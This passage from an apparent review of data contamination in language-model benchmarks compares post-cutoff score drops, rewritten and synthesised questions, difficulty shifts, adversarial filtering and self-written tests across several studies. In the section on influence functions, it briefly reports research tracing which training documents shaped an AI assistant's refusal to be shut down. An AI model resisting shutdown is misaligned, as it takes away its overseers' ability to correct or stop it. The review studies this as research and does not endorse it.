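RealMath was still difficult for the best models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the questions from mathematics papers, at 49.1%, but it solved only 27.9% of those the team classed as hard.

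### Rewording as a check

Evaluators also reword questions to find out whether a benchmark is already contaminated. For *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collected 121 olympiad-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects that a program can check, such as a 10 × 10 matrix with certain properties. They had altered many of the original competition problems and expected little contamination. To confirm this, they had GPT-4o reword the problems and tested 12 models on both versions.

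The two scores were close for every model except o1-mini, whose scores differed by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. That difference would be significant if o1-mini were the only model tested, but if all 12 models were clean and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be about 46%. After the team applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, the difference was no longer significant. It would have had to be just over 5 points.

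The check was also weak for many of the other models because they solved few problems. GPT-4o solved only 3.9%, so contamination could not have raised its score by more than about 4 points. Newer models would provide a better test. The best score in the original study was o3-mini's 60.5%, and by September 2025 GPT-5 had reached 82.0%.

Even a strong model might do equally well on the original and reworded problems because its memory of the original helps with the reworded one. Researchers have since tested this possibility in controlled experiments.

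### Two opposite inferences

When models score lower on new questions than on old ones, researchers often conclude that the old ones were contaminated. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, cite the drops on GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic to support the concern that high scores come from memorisation. When scores don't drop, researchers may conclude that the new questions are clean. Balunović and colleagues took the similar scores on their reworded problems as a sign of minimal contamination in MathConstruct, which consists largely of altered competition problems.

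An evaluator may take a drop in scores on the new questions as evidence against the old test, and equal scores as evidence in favour of the new one. Either inference can be right, but an evaluator willing to make both will never find a problem with the new questions.

The first inference assumes that the new questions are no harder. The second assumes that they are no easier, and that any benefit from exposure would appear in only one of the two scores. If GSM1k is 2 points easier than GSM8K, as Claude 3 Opus's scores might suggest, then GPT-4o's nearly equal scores would mean that its GSM8K score is inflated by about 2 points.

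Writing questions after a model's cutoff still requires these assumptions. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes a system that can generate new documents after any model's cutoff to test library-cataloguing skills. Bommarito calls them "verifiably unseen", but warns that models may still treat machine-written text differently from human writing. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models wrote new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions met the guidelines for the originals but were easier for models, which could hide any inflation in the models' scores on the originals.

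## The view that the drop depends on how the questions are made

Several models did worse on LiveCodeBench problems released after their training cutoffs, but the models in the RealMath study did better on questions from newer papers. LiveCodeBench copies its problems from contest sites, while a language model wrote RealMath's questions. A post-cutoff drop may therefore depend on how the questions are made as well as on what the model trained on. A copied question can match the training data closely enough for memory to help, but a newly written one may not, even if its source was in the training data.

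Most of the evidence for this view comes from one team. In September 2025, *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) reported that eight models showed no general post-cutoff drop on questions synthesised from research papers, and concluded that such questions resist contamination. The team published an expanded version, *Test of Time*, at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026. It reports the same main result and adds several experiments, but concludes instead that a post-cutoff drop is a fragile sign of contamination, because it depends heavily on how evaluators make the questions.

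### No general drop on synthesised questions

The team collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and adapted RealMath's procedure, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The prompt asked for questions that take at least six steps of reasoning. Only 1,098 papers produced suitable questions. Human checkers then rejected 47 of the 1,690 questions, leaving 856 in mathematics and 787 in physics, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

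Eight models from four developers answered the questions without web access, and o4-mini graded the answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff, in percent, with the change in percentage points.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1 → 22.7 (+1.6) | 32.8 → 35.0 (+2.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8 → 26.2 (+4.4) | 33.0 → 35.8 (+2.8) |
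| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 21.6 → 26.7 (+5.1) | 27.9 → 29.4 (+1.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3 → 39.2 (+5.9) | 39.3 → 42.4 (+3.1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 15.1 → 15.5 (+0.4) | 24.4 → 19.2 (−5.2) |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 14.3 → 16.8 (+2.5) | 19.2 → 23.3 (+4.1) |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 31.3 → 36.2 (+4.9) | 49.1 → 45.6 (−3.5) |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8 → 40.5 (+3.7) | 48.8 → 50.4 (+1.6) |

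Scores rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 cases. The average change was +2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). Most of this increase came from physics, where the average change was +3.6 points, compared with +0.8 in mathematics. Comparing the last two, three, four and five months before each cutoff with the same number of months after it also showed no consistent drop.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the 16 changes as independent. All eight models answered the same questions in each subject, so if the later physics papers happened to produce easier questions, all eight physics scores would rise together. All eight did rise, by similar amounts. With this many questions, chance alone gives each model's change a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so independent changes should have a standard deviation of about that size. The physics changes have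 a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, which suggests that they share much of their error. If the models' errors within each subject were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the overall average would be about 2.4 points instead of 0.74, and the interval would run from about −3 to +7. The result is still good evidence against a large general drop, but not against a small one.

The average also hides differences between models. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have the same cutoff, so the same questions count as older and newer for both. In mathematics, o3-mini's score fell by 3.5 points while DeepSeek-R1's rose by 2.2. A general change in difficulty doesn't easily explain this difference. Contamination that helped only o3-mini could explain it, but so could chance, because only about 200 of the mathematics questions predate their cutoff.

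Flawed questions may have hidden part of a drop as well. When the team examined 500 wrong answers, 51% misused a theory or formula, 42% misinterpreted the question and 7% contained a calculation error. Some of the misinterpretations could be due to flawed questions, since a model that turns a theorem into a question can leave out a condition. No model can reliably answer such a question, whether or not the paper was in its training data. If a fifth of the questions were like this, a true drop of 5 points would appear as a drop of 4.

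### Two readings of the same result

In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhang and colleagues suggested that scores stayed level because the questions require several steps of reasoning, so a model can't answer them from memorised text alone. They urged benchmark developers to synthesise questions of this kind instead of regularly collecting new competition problems.

This conclusion didn't follow from the evidence. The team compared its steady scores with drops that other researchers had found on contest problems, but those studies differed from its own in subject, period and models as well as in question-generation method. The team also didn't know whether the eight models had trained on the papers. The scores could have stayed steady because the questions resisted contamination, because there was little contamination, or because the newer questions were easier and hid the effect of contamination.

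In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to treat the absence of a drop as the absence of contamination. They advise evaluators to document how they made their questions, to check any before-and-after pattern against other ways of detecting contamination, and to report how much scores vary when the questions are transformed. This position is much easier to defend because it requires only that different questions about the same material produce different patterns, which the first version had not tested.

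### Cloze questions from the same papers

For the new comparison, the team used cloze questions, and o4-mini chose five terms to blank out in each abstract. Some blanks, like the missing name "Berele" in the earlier example, can be filled from the rest of the abstract, which would tend to make any drop smaller.

A separate copy of o4-mini judged whether each answer matched the missing term, and it agreed with human judgments in 94% of 500 cases. The team also used ROUGE-L and BLEU, two standard measures of how closely two texts match in wording. They tested the three models that RealMath had compared over time on cloze questions from RealMath's papers, and three of their own eight models on cloze questions from 400 of their own papers. The table shows the judge's scores and the gap on each measure. A negative gap means a lower score after the cutoff.

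| Model | Papers | Before (judge) | After (judge) | Gap (judge) | Gap (ROUGE-L) | Gap (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RealMath | 33.86 | 30.03 | −3.83 | −3.85 | −2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath | 48.14 | 42.89 | −5.25 | −5.22 | −3.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath | 45.07 | 41.53 | −3.54 | −4.98 | −6.60 |
| o4-mini | *Test of Time* | 49.70 | 49.00 | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
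| Gemini 2.0 Flash | *Test of Time* | 40.00 | 37.70 | −2.30 | −1.99 | −0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | *Test of Time* | 34.20 | 32.70 | −1.50 | −0.57 | +0.51 |

The results on RealMath's papers are the best evidence for this view. All three models did better on newer papers when the questions were synthesised, but worse by every measure when they were cloze questions. The models and the collection of papers were the same in both cases, and the direction of the change depended on the type of question.

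The results on the team's own papers are much weaker. Six of the nine gaps are smaller than 1 point, and one of those is a gain. The 400 papers provide 2,000 blanks, so even if the blanks were independent and split evenly around the cutoff, each of the judge's three gaps would have a standard error of about 2 points. None of those three is clearly different from zero, and the synthesised questions could have had a similar drop that was too small to detect in the main study.

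Even the larger drops on RealMath's papers need not come from contamination. An abstract from 2025 is more likely than an older one to use a term that became common after the model's cutoff. A model that knew the field's older vocabulary could therefore do better on the older abstracts without having read them. This would be a recency effect, in which a model's legitimate knowledge varies with how close a question's date is to the cutoff.

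Comparing cloze questions with synthesised ones also doesn't isolate the effect of having a language model write the questions. Filling a blank mostly takes recall or a good guess about wording, while a synthesised question requires a long derivation. Either the new wording or the different skill could explain why the patterns differ. o4-mini also helped make both kinds, although it kept the original text for the cloze questions. A better comparison would change a question's wording but keep the task the same.

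### Rewritten code problems and news questions

The team came closer to this with LiveCodeBench. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 of its problems, dated from May 2023 to March 2024, with instructions to keep the algorithm and difficulty but change the names, context and test values. For example, a problem about round brackets became one about square brackets. GPT-4o's and GPT-4's scores on the rewritten problems no longer showed a clear drop after the cutoff.

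This is a better test of wording than the cloze comparison, but it covers only two models. The team explained that developers had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 and a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by the time of the experiment. DeepSeek's models had some of the clearest drops in the original study, and the team could probably have run the withdrawn one itself because the company releases their weights.

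It's also unclear whether GPT-4 could have shown a drop. The original version's training data ended in September 2021, and the GPT-4-Turbo version described earlier had a cutoff of April 2023. Both dates come before the first of the 400 problems. Unless the team used a later version, only GPT-4o had problems on both sides of its cutoff.

The monthly scores are noisy. With about 36 problems a month, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. A change in the gap between older and newer problems is also ambiguous without the scores for each, because two different changes could remove the drop. If rewriting stops memory from helping, scores should fall on the older problems and stay about the same on the newer ones. If scores rise on the newer problems instead, the rewriting may have made those problems easier.

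If the drop did disappear because rewriting blocked memory, the explanation in *Beyond Memorization* needs revising, because it credits the long chains of reasoning in the synthesised questions. The rewritten code problems need no more reasoning than the originals, and Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as intentionally lightweight. In that case, a change in wording would be enough to disrupt recall, at least for these problems.

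The team repeated the experiment with news. They turned dated event descriptions from Wikipedia's Current Events archives into multiple-choice questions. o4-mini then reworded each question but left the answer options unchanged. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Gap with original wording | Gap with new wording | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
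| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |

Rewording moved all three gaps in the same direction, by 2.0 to 3.9 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the models answered the same reworded questions. If o4-mini made the later questions slightly clearer, all three models would score higher on them. About two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's original drop also remained after rewording. Some drop is expected here even without contamination, since a model can't have learned about events from after its training ended.

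o4-mini had a part in all these experiments. It wrote the synthesised questions, chose the blanks, reworded the code and news questions, graded the mathematics and physics answers, and took some of the tests itself. If it was too generous to its own answers, its scores would be too high both before and after its cutoff, so the gap might not change much. Its cutoff is a more serious problem. o4-mini's training data ended in June 2024, near the middle of the 26 months, and it might write different questions about papers it had trained on. It could, for instance, find harder questions in familiar theorems. This would make the questions easier after June 2024 for every model and hide a drop. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a second question writer with a different cutoff could have tested it.

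### Tracing answers back to training documents

To find out why the two kinds of question behave differently, Zhang and colleagues examined which training documents affected a model's answers. They used influence functions, which estimate from the trained model how the probability of an answer would change if the model were retrained without a given document. Retraining would measure this more directly, but doing it for thousands of documents would take far too much computation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) had made the technique practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

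Let *f* be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, and let *L* be its loss on a document, which measures how badly it predicts the document's text. The document's influence on the answer is approximately

−∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*

Here ∇*f* lists how much *f* would change with a small increase in each of the model's weights. The expression −*H*⁻¹∇*L* estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change, and therefore how far one document can move the weights. Multiplying each entry of ∇*f* by the matching entry of −*H*⁻¹∇*L* and adding the results gives the estimated effect on *f*.

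Suppose a model had only two weights, and training on the document would shift the first by 2 and the second by −1. If *f* rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 1 for each unit increase in the second, the influence is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. This is positive, so training on the document makes the answer more likely. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate *H*.

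For this experiment the team selected 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B Instruct and made one cloze question and one synthesised question from each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

| Position of the source paper | Cloze questions | Synthesised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
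| In the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The difference is much too large to be chance. But the result for synthesised questions is also far above chance, since a randomly chosen document would rank first only once in 10,000 tries. Some of the source papers still seem to have strongly affected the answers to the synthesised questions. The result therefore supports the claim that synthesis weakens the link to the source, but not that it always removes the link.

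Shared wording may account for much of the contrast. Grosse and colleagues looked for the documents that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these documents shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, they were related to the refusal in theme, and included a passage from a novel about the computer Hal. OLMo 2 7B is between these two models in size. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell to almost zero when the order of key phrases was reversed. A cloze question repeats nearly all of an abstract in the original order, so its source could easily rank first because the text matches, whether or not the model relied on memory to fill the blank.

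Another explanation for the drop is the difference between recall and reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers, then searched each question's top 500 for the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero.

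The mathematical answers depended more on documents that demonstrate a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the influential documents included computer code and textbook-style exercises for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced others. The contrast between cloze and synthesised questions looks very similar, and could appear even if a person had written all 80 questions. The sample of 10,000 documents in *Test of Time* would have left out most of the other texts that teach the relevant mathematics, so it can't show what the model relied on when the source paper ranked low.

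Influence functions estimate changes in the probability of a given text. Ruis and colleagues cautioned that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown that the method also predicts whether a model's own written answers are correct. In a smaller test, they did find some evidence that it does. When they removed the most influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

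Even if the influence scores are accurate, they measure how easily an answer can be traced to its source, not how test scores change over time. All 40 papers were in OLMo 2's training data, so the experiment had no unseen papers for comparison and could not show the clear lack of post-cutoff drop that Zhang and colleagues report for synthesised questions from contaminated papers. To connect the two findings, they would need to test OLMo 2 on papers from before and after its cutoff and check whether the cloze scores fell more than the synthesised ones.

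### Model-written questions that do show a drop

After the LiveCodeBench experiment, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Test of Time* that generating questions with a language model "systematically removes" the post-cutoff drop. Other benchmarks contradict this conclusion, which is stronger than the paper's general claim that the drop is sensitive to how the questions are made.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026, with 200 questions for each month. A GPT model writes 70 of each month's questions from research reports, and a program generates the other 130 from market and economic data. One of the program's questions asks on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close. Because the mix stays the same every month, a change in the question-generation method can't explain a drop.

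Li and colleagues compared each model's accuracy in the first and last four months of roughly the year before its release. Accuracy fell by 50.2 points for GPT-6 Astra, 46.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.8 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the team separated the questions by source, all three models' accuracy fell on both the model-written and the program-written questions.

As a control, the team also gave the questions to four Qwen2.5 models, which came out before the period began. Their average accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points over the same months, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. But these models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so their scores could hardly have fallen much further. Still, it would take an extraordinary increase in difficulty to lower Astra's accuracy by 50 points, and Astra's decline was concentrated near the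 end of its training period.

FinCutBench also includes a check that would have been useful in *Test of Time*. Because a GPT model wrote some of the questions, Li and colleagues looked at whether GPT models had an advantage on them. Sol also did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 on the questions generated by a program, so its lead did not depend on a related model writing the questions.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found a similar decline with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that automatically generates forecasting questions from daily news. The models' accuracy fell significantly between January 2020 and December 2024. The decline began before the cutoff, so it probably reflects a gradual loss of relevant knowledge as well as the models' having seen the outcomes of older events.

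FinCutBench is designed to test facts that a model can't reliably work out from earlier information, so even an uncontaminated model should do worse on events after its knowledge cutoff. These drops are therefore not evidence that the questions leaked, but they do show that a time pattern can persist when a language model writes the questions. The type of answer may matter more than who or what writes the question. A model can sometimes derive the answer to a theorem question without having read the paper, but it can't reliably work out the day a stock index reached its low. That would explain why synthesised mathematics questions show little or no drop while model-written finance questions show a very large one, and why GPT-4o mini still did worse on later news after o4-mini had reworded the questions.

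## The view that score gaps reflect difficulty and selection

A model can score lower on new questions even if it never trained on the old ones. The new questions may be harder, or the evaluator may have selected them in a way that disadvantages some models. On this view, many score gaps that look like contamination come from differences in difficulty or selection. The best-documented example comes from image recognition.

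### A rebuilt image test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition models. By 2019, researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so the scores might have overstated what the models could do. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions.

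Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against repeated tuning as the cause, because newer models had been through more of it and should have lost the most. Even a method from before deep learning, which scored only 35.1% on the old test, lost 11 points.

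Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in its label. They then built three test sets from the same pool of images.

| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
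| From those with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so choosing different correctly labelled images changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks in the study.

### Why the matching failed

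The drop in the first row of the table is puzzling because the matched images had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals (73% against 71%) and should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies, which were rough estimates because only about ten workers had judged each image.

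An invented example shows how noise can make the new test harder. Suppose 90% of people would approve a clear image and 70% an unclear one. Out of 1,000 original images, 900 are clear, because the original team had removed most of the unclear ones. Out of 1,000 new candidates, only 200 are clear. Ten workers judge each image, and the new team matches images from the two sets that exactly nine workers approve. A clear image has a 38.7% chance of exactly nine approvals, and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance.

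- Among the originals, about 349 clear images and 12 unclear ones get nine approvals, so 97% of this group is clear.
- Among the candidates, about 77 clear images and 97 unclear ones do, so only 44% of this group is clear.

Both groups have a measured selection frequency of exactly 90%. But a model that recognises 80% of clear images and 60% of unclear ones would score 79% on the originals and 69% on the new images, even if it had not memorised or overfitted anything. If ten more workers judged the same images, average approval would be about 89% for the originals and 79% for the new images.

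Engstrom and colleagues did essentially this, with 40 workers per image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images' small apparent advantage had become a clear deficit. Using the better measurements reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and statistically modeling the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from the matching.

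The correction also weakens part of the original argument against overfitting. After the correction, each extra point on the old test came with 1.01 points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09, so newer models no longer clearly lost less than older ones. They didn't clearly lose more either, and the remaining 3.6-point gap could include some overfitting.

Another explanation, from *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), is that many photographs have more than one correct label, but the usual scoring accepts only one. Across 315 models, the drop was about 6 to 14 points with the usual scoring and 0 to 6 points with a measure that accounts for all valid labels. The two explanations probably overlap, since a photograph of several objects may also get fewer approvals for any one of them.

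The same problem can affect language tests if evaluators match questions on a noisy estimate of difficulty, such as one reviewer's rating. GSM1k avoids this noise by matching on answer size, which a program can measure exactly, but answer size is only one part of difficulty.

### Contests that get harder

Programming contests can become harder for models because the mix of problems changes. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of 584 problems from leading contests, shows how much the mix matters. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems involving "two pointers", a technique for scanning a list from two positions, but only 37% of those involving segment trees, a way of storing data to answer questions about ranges. The segment-tree problems were much harder. Adjusted for difficulty, the model's rating on the scale used for human contestants was higher for segment trees (2495) than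 for two pointers (1923).

Suppose a contest series had equal numbers of two-pointers and segment-tree problems, then changed to three segment-tree problems for every two-pointers problem. The model's score would fall from 56% to 46.5%, even though neither the model nor its exposure had changed.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* also reports that three models with different training cutoffs all did worse in recent contests. Harder contests explain this shared decline better than contamination does, because contamination should affect the models at different dates. Recent contests may be harder for models because contest writers now choose problems that exploit models' weaknesses. Difficulty ratings based on human contestants' results would miss much of this change.

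Large gaps also appear among problems that are all old enough to have leaked. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on problems from before both models' cutoffs and found that both did far worse on some kinds, such as hard dynamic programming. The problems' dates can't explain that difference, although solutions to the harder ones may also be rarer online.

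If evaluators test each new model on the latest contests, rising difficulty makes progress look smaller than it is. Models that improve by 8 points a year on contests that become 5 points harder each year will appear to improve by only 3. For a single model, rising difficulty also makes the score drop after the training cutoff larger than contamination alone would cause.

### Rewording that changes the problem

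Rewording a question can change its difficulty even when the solution stays the same. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reword addition problems and kept seven versions. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, did best on average when the question began "Find the sum of" and worst when it began "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

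The team then deliberately contaminated the model by training it on 700 of the 1,000 pairs of numbers, each in one of the seven wordings. At some number lengths, the model did better on unseen pairs in an easy wording than on training pairs in a hard one. Newer models are probably less sensitive to the wording of a sum, but the experiment shows that rewording questions can hide contamination if the new wording is easier, or make a model look contaminated when it isn't if the new wording is harder.

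A rewrite can also alter a problem's assumptions. The LiveCodeBench problem described earlier asks for two numbers that add up to a target, and its rewritten version asks for two weights. Numbers can be negative but weights can't, so a program for the second version could safely ignore any item heavier than the target. If the hidden tests still contained negative numbers, this reasonable program would fail. (A later section looks at how researchers score the fidelity of rewrites.)

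If only newer models get the rewritten questions, a capability trend will understate progress when the rewrites are harder and exaggerate it when they are easier. Broken questions mostly hide progress, because they cap the score. If a tenth of the questions can't be answered correctly, a perfect model scores 90%, and the best models will appear to stop improving as they near that score.

### A new question writer

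Evaluators who generate new questions each year will probably switch to newer models to write them. RealMath used o3-mini by default, while *Test of Time* used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A trend drawn through both benchmarks would therefore include a change in the models that wrote the questions.

More capable models seem to have better control over the difficulty of the questions they write. In *Ask-E* (2026), five models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote questions for target difficulty ranges, and the more capable models hit the targets more reliably. *CoDiQ* (2026) ranks reasoning models by the hardest solvable questions they can write over eight rounds.

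This evidence is indirect, because both studies asked for a level of difficulty. Without such a request, a capable writer may still produce easy questions. In the reading-comprehension experiment from *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), which Bommarito cites, model-written questions were easier than human-written ones, with one exception.

The choice of question writer can also change the score gaps between models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that some writers produced overly long questions, which made smaller models score higher than they did on the original questions. This would narrow the gap between stronger and smaller models if the stronger ones gained less from the extra text.

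To isolate the writer's effect, Bommarito gave 15 models the same briefs for library documents and recorded which model wrote each one. One model produced no document for 14.6% of requests, mostly those for short texts. Bommarito raised the output limit and removed the affected records, but an evaluator who missed this fault would have ended up testing on longer documents after switching to that model.

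A stronger question writer hides progress if its questions are harder. Suppose last year's model scored 60% and this year's would score 70% on the same questions. If the new writer's questions lower scores by 10 points, this year's model also scores 60%, and the trend is flat. If they raise scores by 5 points, it scores 75%, and the trend shows 15 points of progress instead of 10.

### Questions selected because a model fails them

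Evaluators often make a test harder by removing the questions that existing models can answer. This usually exaggerates how much later models improve on the ones used for filtering. Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 questions and the evaluator keeps the 400 it failed. If it gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. A new model that is no more capable, but whose mistakes are unrelated, would score 60%. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still look like progress.

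*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right answer 38.3% of the time when it saw only the four options. Ovcharov showed it each set of options eight times, in random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. Haiku's options-only score on the remaining 8,128 questions fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%, so many of the remaining questions were easy for it to answer from the options alone.

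Similar effects appeared in older models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with 18 models. Stronger filter models generally lowered all models' scores, but scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers people disagreed about.

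Many benchmarks now filter questions with a panel of models instead of a single one. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a panel model's own vote can only lower its score or leave it unchanged, as long as the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored. The model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a question on the borderline, and then the question stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it.

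Li measured this penalty by forming random panels from stored results. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a model scored 4.07 points lower when it was on an eight-model panel than when an outside model took its place. With 96 models on the panel, the penalty was 0.39 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the penalty with an eight-model panel was 6.48 points.

Part of the penalty carries over to answers and models that had no role in the filtering. When the panel voted on one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and Li scored its members on another, the members lost 1.24 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one model family, that family's models outside the panel lost 0.66 points relative to similar models from unaffected families, with a more varied panel as the baseline.

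The effect is harder to measure in a published benchmark. MMLU-Pro excludes MMLU questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, four of them from the Llama 2 line. Five of the panel models did 1.68 points worse on the remaining MMLU questions than their overall scores would suggest, compared with similar models outside the panel. Llama 2 13B lost 5.36 points by this measure, while Yi-6B gained 1.06. A later review also removed some questions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have more answer options, Li estimated a similar penalty of 1.57 points, but about 14% of comparison groups drawn from models outside the panel showed a penalty at least as large.

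Filtering can also make uncontaminated questions look contaminated. If only the new questions were filtered, the models used to filter them will do worse on them than on the old questions, even if neither set was in their training data.

### Models that answer their own questions

A model may have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and take each other's tests. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. On average, a model's result was 0.103 higher on its own test than on a human-written one in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, these gaps would be about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

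Wrong answer keys were the largest cause of the advantage. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test, and gets credit for it. In mathematics, wrong keys alone gave an advantage of 0.092, compared with 0.025 from the choice of topics and 0.021 from the style of writing. The three effects add up to more than the total advantage, so they overlap.

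However, the human-written tests were not a neutral baseline. Some models did relatively badly on almost all the model-written tests, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to contamination that had raised those models' scores on the human-written ones. An uncontaminated model would then look worse than it should on the human-written test, making its self-advantage look too large.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that models did better on translation tests they had written themselves. The advantage grew when the models also graded the translations, and each model ranked itself first.

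Other benchmarks show little or no self-advantage. In *BenchBench* (2026), most model families did slightly better on computer-science questions from their own family, but Claude and Qwen3 did worse on their own. Those two families may simply have written harder questions. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found an advantage close to zero for tests written by GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA models, and no family got the highest score on its own test. Self-advantage is therefore a risk, but its size varies, so evaluators cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Checking the answer key independently should remove much of it.

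When a model scores too high on questions it wrote, the effect on a trend depends on which model writes the questions. If an old model keeps writing them, its own score is inflated and later models seem to have improved less than they did. If each new model writes the test it is first scored on, the trend exaggerates progress.

### Drops that follow each model's cutoff

Supporters of the contamination view can rightly reply that difficulty alone doesn't explain the LiveCodeBench drops described earlier, which came at different dates for different models, close to each model's own cutoff. Harder questions should lower all models' scores by similar amounts, as the rebuilt ImageNet test did for models spanning a decade.

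Difficulty can still affect the size of each drop. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* says LiveCodeBench proved that models reason significantly worse on new problems. The different dates of the drops are good evidence that exposure mattered, but they don't show that it caused the whole of each drop.

Changing which model writes a benchmark's questions could even cause a score drop near one model's training cutoff. Suppose model A writes the questions until March, when the evaluator replaces it with the newer model B. If each model does better on its own questions, A's score will fall in March and B's will rise. If A's training also ended around then, its drop would look like contamination. LiveCodeBench avoids this particular problem because it copies its questions from contests.

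## Does rewriting a question remove the benefit of having seen it?

In *Test of Time*, scores on synthesised questions stayed level across the training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rewriting changes the material so much that having trained on it no longer helps a model. If so, contamination does not inflate scores on rewritten questions. If training on the material still helps, the scores could be inflated, and something else kept them level. To test this, researchers have deliberately contaminated models whose uncontaminated scores they knew.

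### Training on reworded questions

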